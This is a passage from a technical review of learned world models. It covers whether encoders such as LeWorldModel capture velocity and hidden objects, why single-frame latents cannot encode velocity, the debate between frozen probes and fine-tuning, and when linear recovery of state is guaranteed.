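They also tested whether the form of the input matters when no information is missing. They passed the true CartPole state through zero to three invertible nonlinear layers before giving it to LeWorldModel. The model solved the task with zero layers or one, but not with two or three. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two. It also failed with pictures, where the error was slightly above 1%. A rollout starts from the latent and can amplify errors that would look negligible in a table of probe results.

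In these experiments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used a regression probe within the LeWorldModel planner. The original planner compares the final predicted latent with the latent of the goal. Their version applied a frozen MLP probe to every predicted latent and measured how far the decoded state was from the goal, which earned more reward. This suggests that distance between latents is a poor guide to progress on these tasks, even though the latents contain useful information that a probe can extract.

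### Why a single frame loses velocity

LeWorldModel's encoder processes one frame at a time, and a still frame of the ball is the same whether the ball is rolling left or right. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this observation into a short proof. Let q be the configuration of a scene, meaning the positions and angles of everything in it. If the camera has no motion blur, the frame depends only on q. The latent depends only on the frame, so

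z = encoder(frame(q)) = h(q)

for some function h. Two scenes with the same configuration and opposite velocities have exactly the same latent, however large the encoder and however long its training. A probe on a single latent can predict velocity only as well as the configuration itself can. The proof does not cover V-JEPA 2, whose patches span two frames, or a recurrent model such as DreamerV3.

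A predictor that receives only this latent has the same limitation. Suppose the ball is at mark 35 and is equally likely to move 5 marks left or right. If the latent encodes position linearly, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the latent for mark 35, although the ball will be at mark 30 or 40. A still picture of a goal cannot specify velocity either, so a planner that compares single-frame latents cannot distinguish stopping at the goal from rushing through it.

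On OGBench-Cube, a linear probe on DINO-WM, whose encoder was trained on still images, predicted the arm's joint velocities with a correlation of 0.763, and an MLP probe reached 0.852. If the probes received single frames, the proof implies that these scores come from a relationship between the arm's pose and its velocity in the data. Such a relationship is likely because a simple program controlled the arm in these recordings. DINO-WM's advantage over LeWorldModel may then come from encoding the pose in more detail.

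Zhang and colleagues ran linear velocity probes on the released LeWorldModel models for four tasks. On single latents, velocity R² was between −0.003 and 0, while position probes on the same latents scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Velocity R² stayed near zero when the probes received the latents of two or three successive frames.

The results for several frames are surprising, because subtracting one position from the next gives the distance moved. One possible reason is that the position estimates are too imprecise. On the ball's track, an R² of 0.95 for position means a typical error of 6.5 marks. If the errors in neighbouring frames are independent, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 9.1 marks. If velocities are also spread evenly between −5 and 5 marks per frame, the best possible R² for velocity is only 0.09. Raising the R² for position to 0.9977 would raise that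 limit to 0.68.

However, the probes may also have missed information that was available. In TwoRoom, the dot's true position alone predicted its velocity with an R² of 0.077. A linear probe can recover that position almost perfectly from the latent, so a well-fitted linear probe for velocity should have reached about 0.07, but it scored −0.002. The score of zero for pairs of latents is also hard to reconcile with Singh's result, which recovered the summed actions from pairs with an R² of 0.929, although Singh used a different trained model and frames five steps apart. The proof for single frames doesn't depend on the probe scores, but those scores are only weak evidence that velocity is missing from pairs of latents.

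Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider provide evidence that velocity can be present in a learned world model. They probed LeWorldModel, with image inputs, for velocity using an MLP that received three successive latents. The probe's error was 10% of the control's when the model used three frames and 130% when it used one. A researcher who probes one latent at a time could therefore conclude that the whole model lacks velocity, even though its predictor receives several latents and can compare them.

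### Testing opposite velocities

Zhang and colleagues tested the predictor as well as the latents. They set up two scenes with the same configuration and opposite velocities, rolled out the model from each without further actions, and measured how far the two predictions moved apart. On Push-T, the true scenes separated by more than 230 pixels, but the released LeWorldModel predicted a separation less than 1% as large. The model predicted the correct direction 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

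This test was unfair in one respect, because the model had never been trained on objects that keep moving by themselves. Objects in Push-T normally stop almost at once when nothing pushes them, but Zhang and colleagues removed this damping for the test. The model's failure shows that it did not learn to predict continued motion without a push, which the normal Push-T task does not require.

They therefore built three simulations in which velocity matters: a freely rolling ball, a pendulum, and a cart with a pole. They compared predictors given one latent with predictors given three. They also tested a new design, TI-JEPA, which adds a separate motion code to the latent. A small network computes this code from the differences between successive single-frame latents, and the model must predict both the next motion code and the next position. In the table, a separation of 1 means the predictions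 moved apart as far as the true scenes did.

| Simulation | Separation, one latent | Separation, three latents | Separation, TI-JEPA | Velocity correlation, TI-JEPA's motion code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 0 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Cart and pole | 0 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 0.30 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because identical inputs must give identical predictions. Three latents restored most of the separation for the ball and the pendulum, which supports the idea that a predictor can find velocity by comparing latents. But a separation near 1 does not guarantee correct predictions. On the pendulum, TI-JEPA predicted the correct direction only 62.5% of the time.

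The explicit motion code also improved planning. When the task was to reach a goal and stop there, TI-JEPA finished closer to the goal than the one-latent model by 23% with the ball, 55% with the pendulum and 64% with the cart and pole. The cart and pole improved the most, even though it had the lowest correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the true velocities. The probe's score was therefore a poor guide to how useful the motion code would be, possibly because the predictor uses velocity in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

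### Objects that are out of view

The same proof applies to hidden objects. When the ball is behind the screen, the frame is the same whether the ball is at mark 45 or 55, so a single-frame latent cannot distinguish the two. A model that tracks the ball must have a memory or receive frames from before it disappeared. A model with a fixed window of recent frames loses the ball once the window no longer includes a frame with the ball visible. Lillemark and colleagues report that existing video models then often replace the old objects with new ones.

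The paper's own model, FloWM, avoids this by keeping copies of its memory map, each moving at a different velocity. It writes each new frame to the same place in every copy, which is the part of the map currently in view. Suppose the ball is rolling right at 5 marks per frame. In the copy that moves at 5 marks per frame, the trace of the ball from earlier frames arrives exactly where the new frame shows the ball, so the two reinforce each other. In the other copies, the old trace and the new one land in different places. After the ball disappears at mark 40, no new frames arrive for that part of the map, but the trace keeps moving and reaches mark 55 three frames later.

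If the earlier frames leave the speed uncertain, several copies may contain a strong trace. Copies moving at 4, 5 and 6 marks per frame would put the ball at 52, 55 and 58, which covers the range of the belief in the earlier example. This mechanism doesn't guarantee that the trace strengths match the correct probabilities. A binned probe could test whether they match, unlike a probe for the average position.

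On two- and three-dimensional video tasks with a limited view, Lillemark and colleagues found that FloWM predicted future frames more accurately than diffusion models, recurrent models and models with other kinds of memory. A model that redraws an object correctly when it comes back into view must have retained some information about its motion. A probe fitted while the object is hidden would test this more directly, but it would need two controls. One should use only the object's last visible position, its velocity at that moment and the time since, because simple extrapolation from these can give a good score. The other should be an untrained FloWM, because the movement of the map is built into the network rather than learned.

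### Fine-tuning as a test of learned physics

All the probes described so far leave the world model frozen. Some researchers instead test for learned physics by fine-tuning, which continues the network's training on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. It predicted them accurately, but after they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They concluded that the network predicted orbits using learned shortcuts instead of Newtonian mechanics.

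*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) disputes this kind of test, arguing that adapting a network can destroy the structure the researcher wants to measure. It reports correlations above 0.90 for physical quantities with frozen probes and about 0.05 after adaptation. If fine-tuning changes the activations that much, a failure afterwards does not show that the original network lacked the information.

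The frozen probe's success does not settle the question either. A planet's position relative to the Sun determines the gravitational force on it, so a probe may be able to compute the force from activations that encode only position. Fitting the same probe with the positions themselves as input would show how much of the score this explains. Even if the activations encode more than position, a frozen probe does not test whether the network applies the same law when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues were asking. The two methods can therefore disagree without either measurement being wrong.

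### When linear recovery is guaranteed

Most of the evidence for linear encoding comes from fitting probes to particular networks, but Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a result about LeJEPA, the method from which LeWorldModel takes its normality loss, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the underlying variables can be recovered linearly from a single frame, up to a rotation, if they are normally distributed and the frame contains them.

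"Up to a rotation" means that the latent is z = Qs, where s is the list of true variables and Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects it. Multiplying by Qᵀ reverses this, so s = Qᵀz. Each true variable is a weighted sum of latent coordinates, so a linear probe can recover it exactly. Distances between latents also equal distances between states, so a planner can compare states by comparing their latents.

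The assumption of normality matters because the training loss pushes the latents towards a normal distribution. If the ball's positions are spread evenly along the track, no linear function of position is normally distributed, so an encoder with a single latent coordinate would have to stretch the ends of the track relative to the middle. The best linear probe for position would then have an R² of 3/π, or about 0.955, while an MLP could reach 1. An encoder with more coordinates can match the normal distribution in other ways. Singh's linear probe reached 0.9977 in TwoRoom, although nothing in that task makes positions normally distributed. The assumptions are therefore sufficient for linear recovery but not always necessary.

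An encoding can be nonlinear even when its latents are normally distributed. In two dimensions, for example, an encoder could rotate each state around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, which creates a spiral distortion but leaves the latents normally distributed. A prediction loss can help to rule out such distortions when the state changes randomly, because a nonlinear function of a variable is then harder to predict than the variable itself. If a normally distributed variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value and the rest of the change is random noise, the current value explains 81% of the variation in the next value but only 66% of the variation in its square. In a fully deterministic simulation such as CartPole, a flexible enough predictor can predict both perfectly, so the loss no longer helps to rule out nonlinear encodings.

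The guarantee requires the frame to contain the variable. A single frame contains the ball's position but not its velocity, so the guarantee can cover position, but it can cover velocity only if the encoder receives several frames at once.
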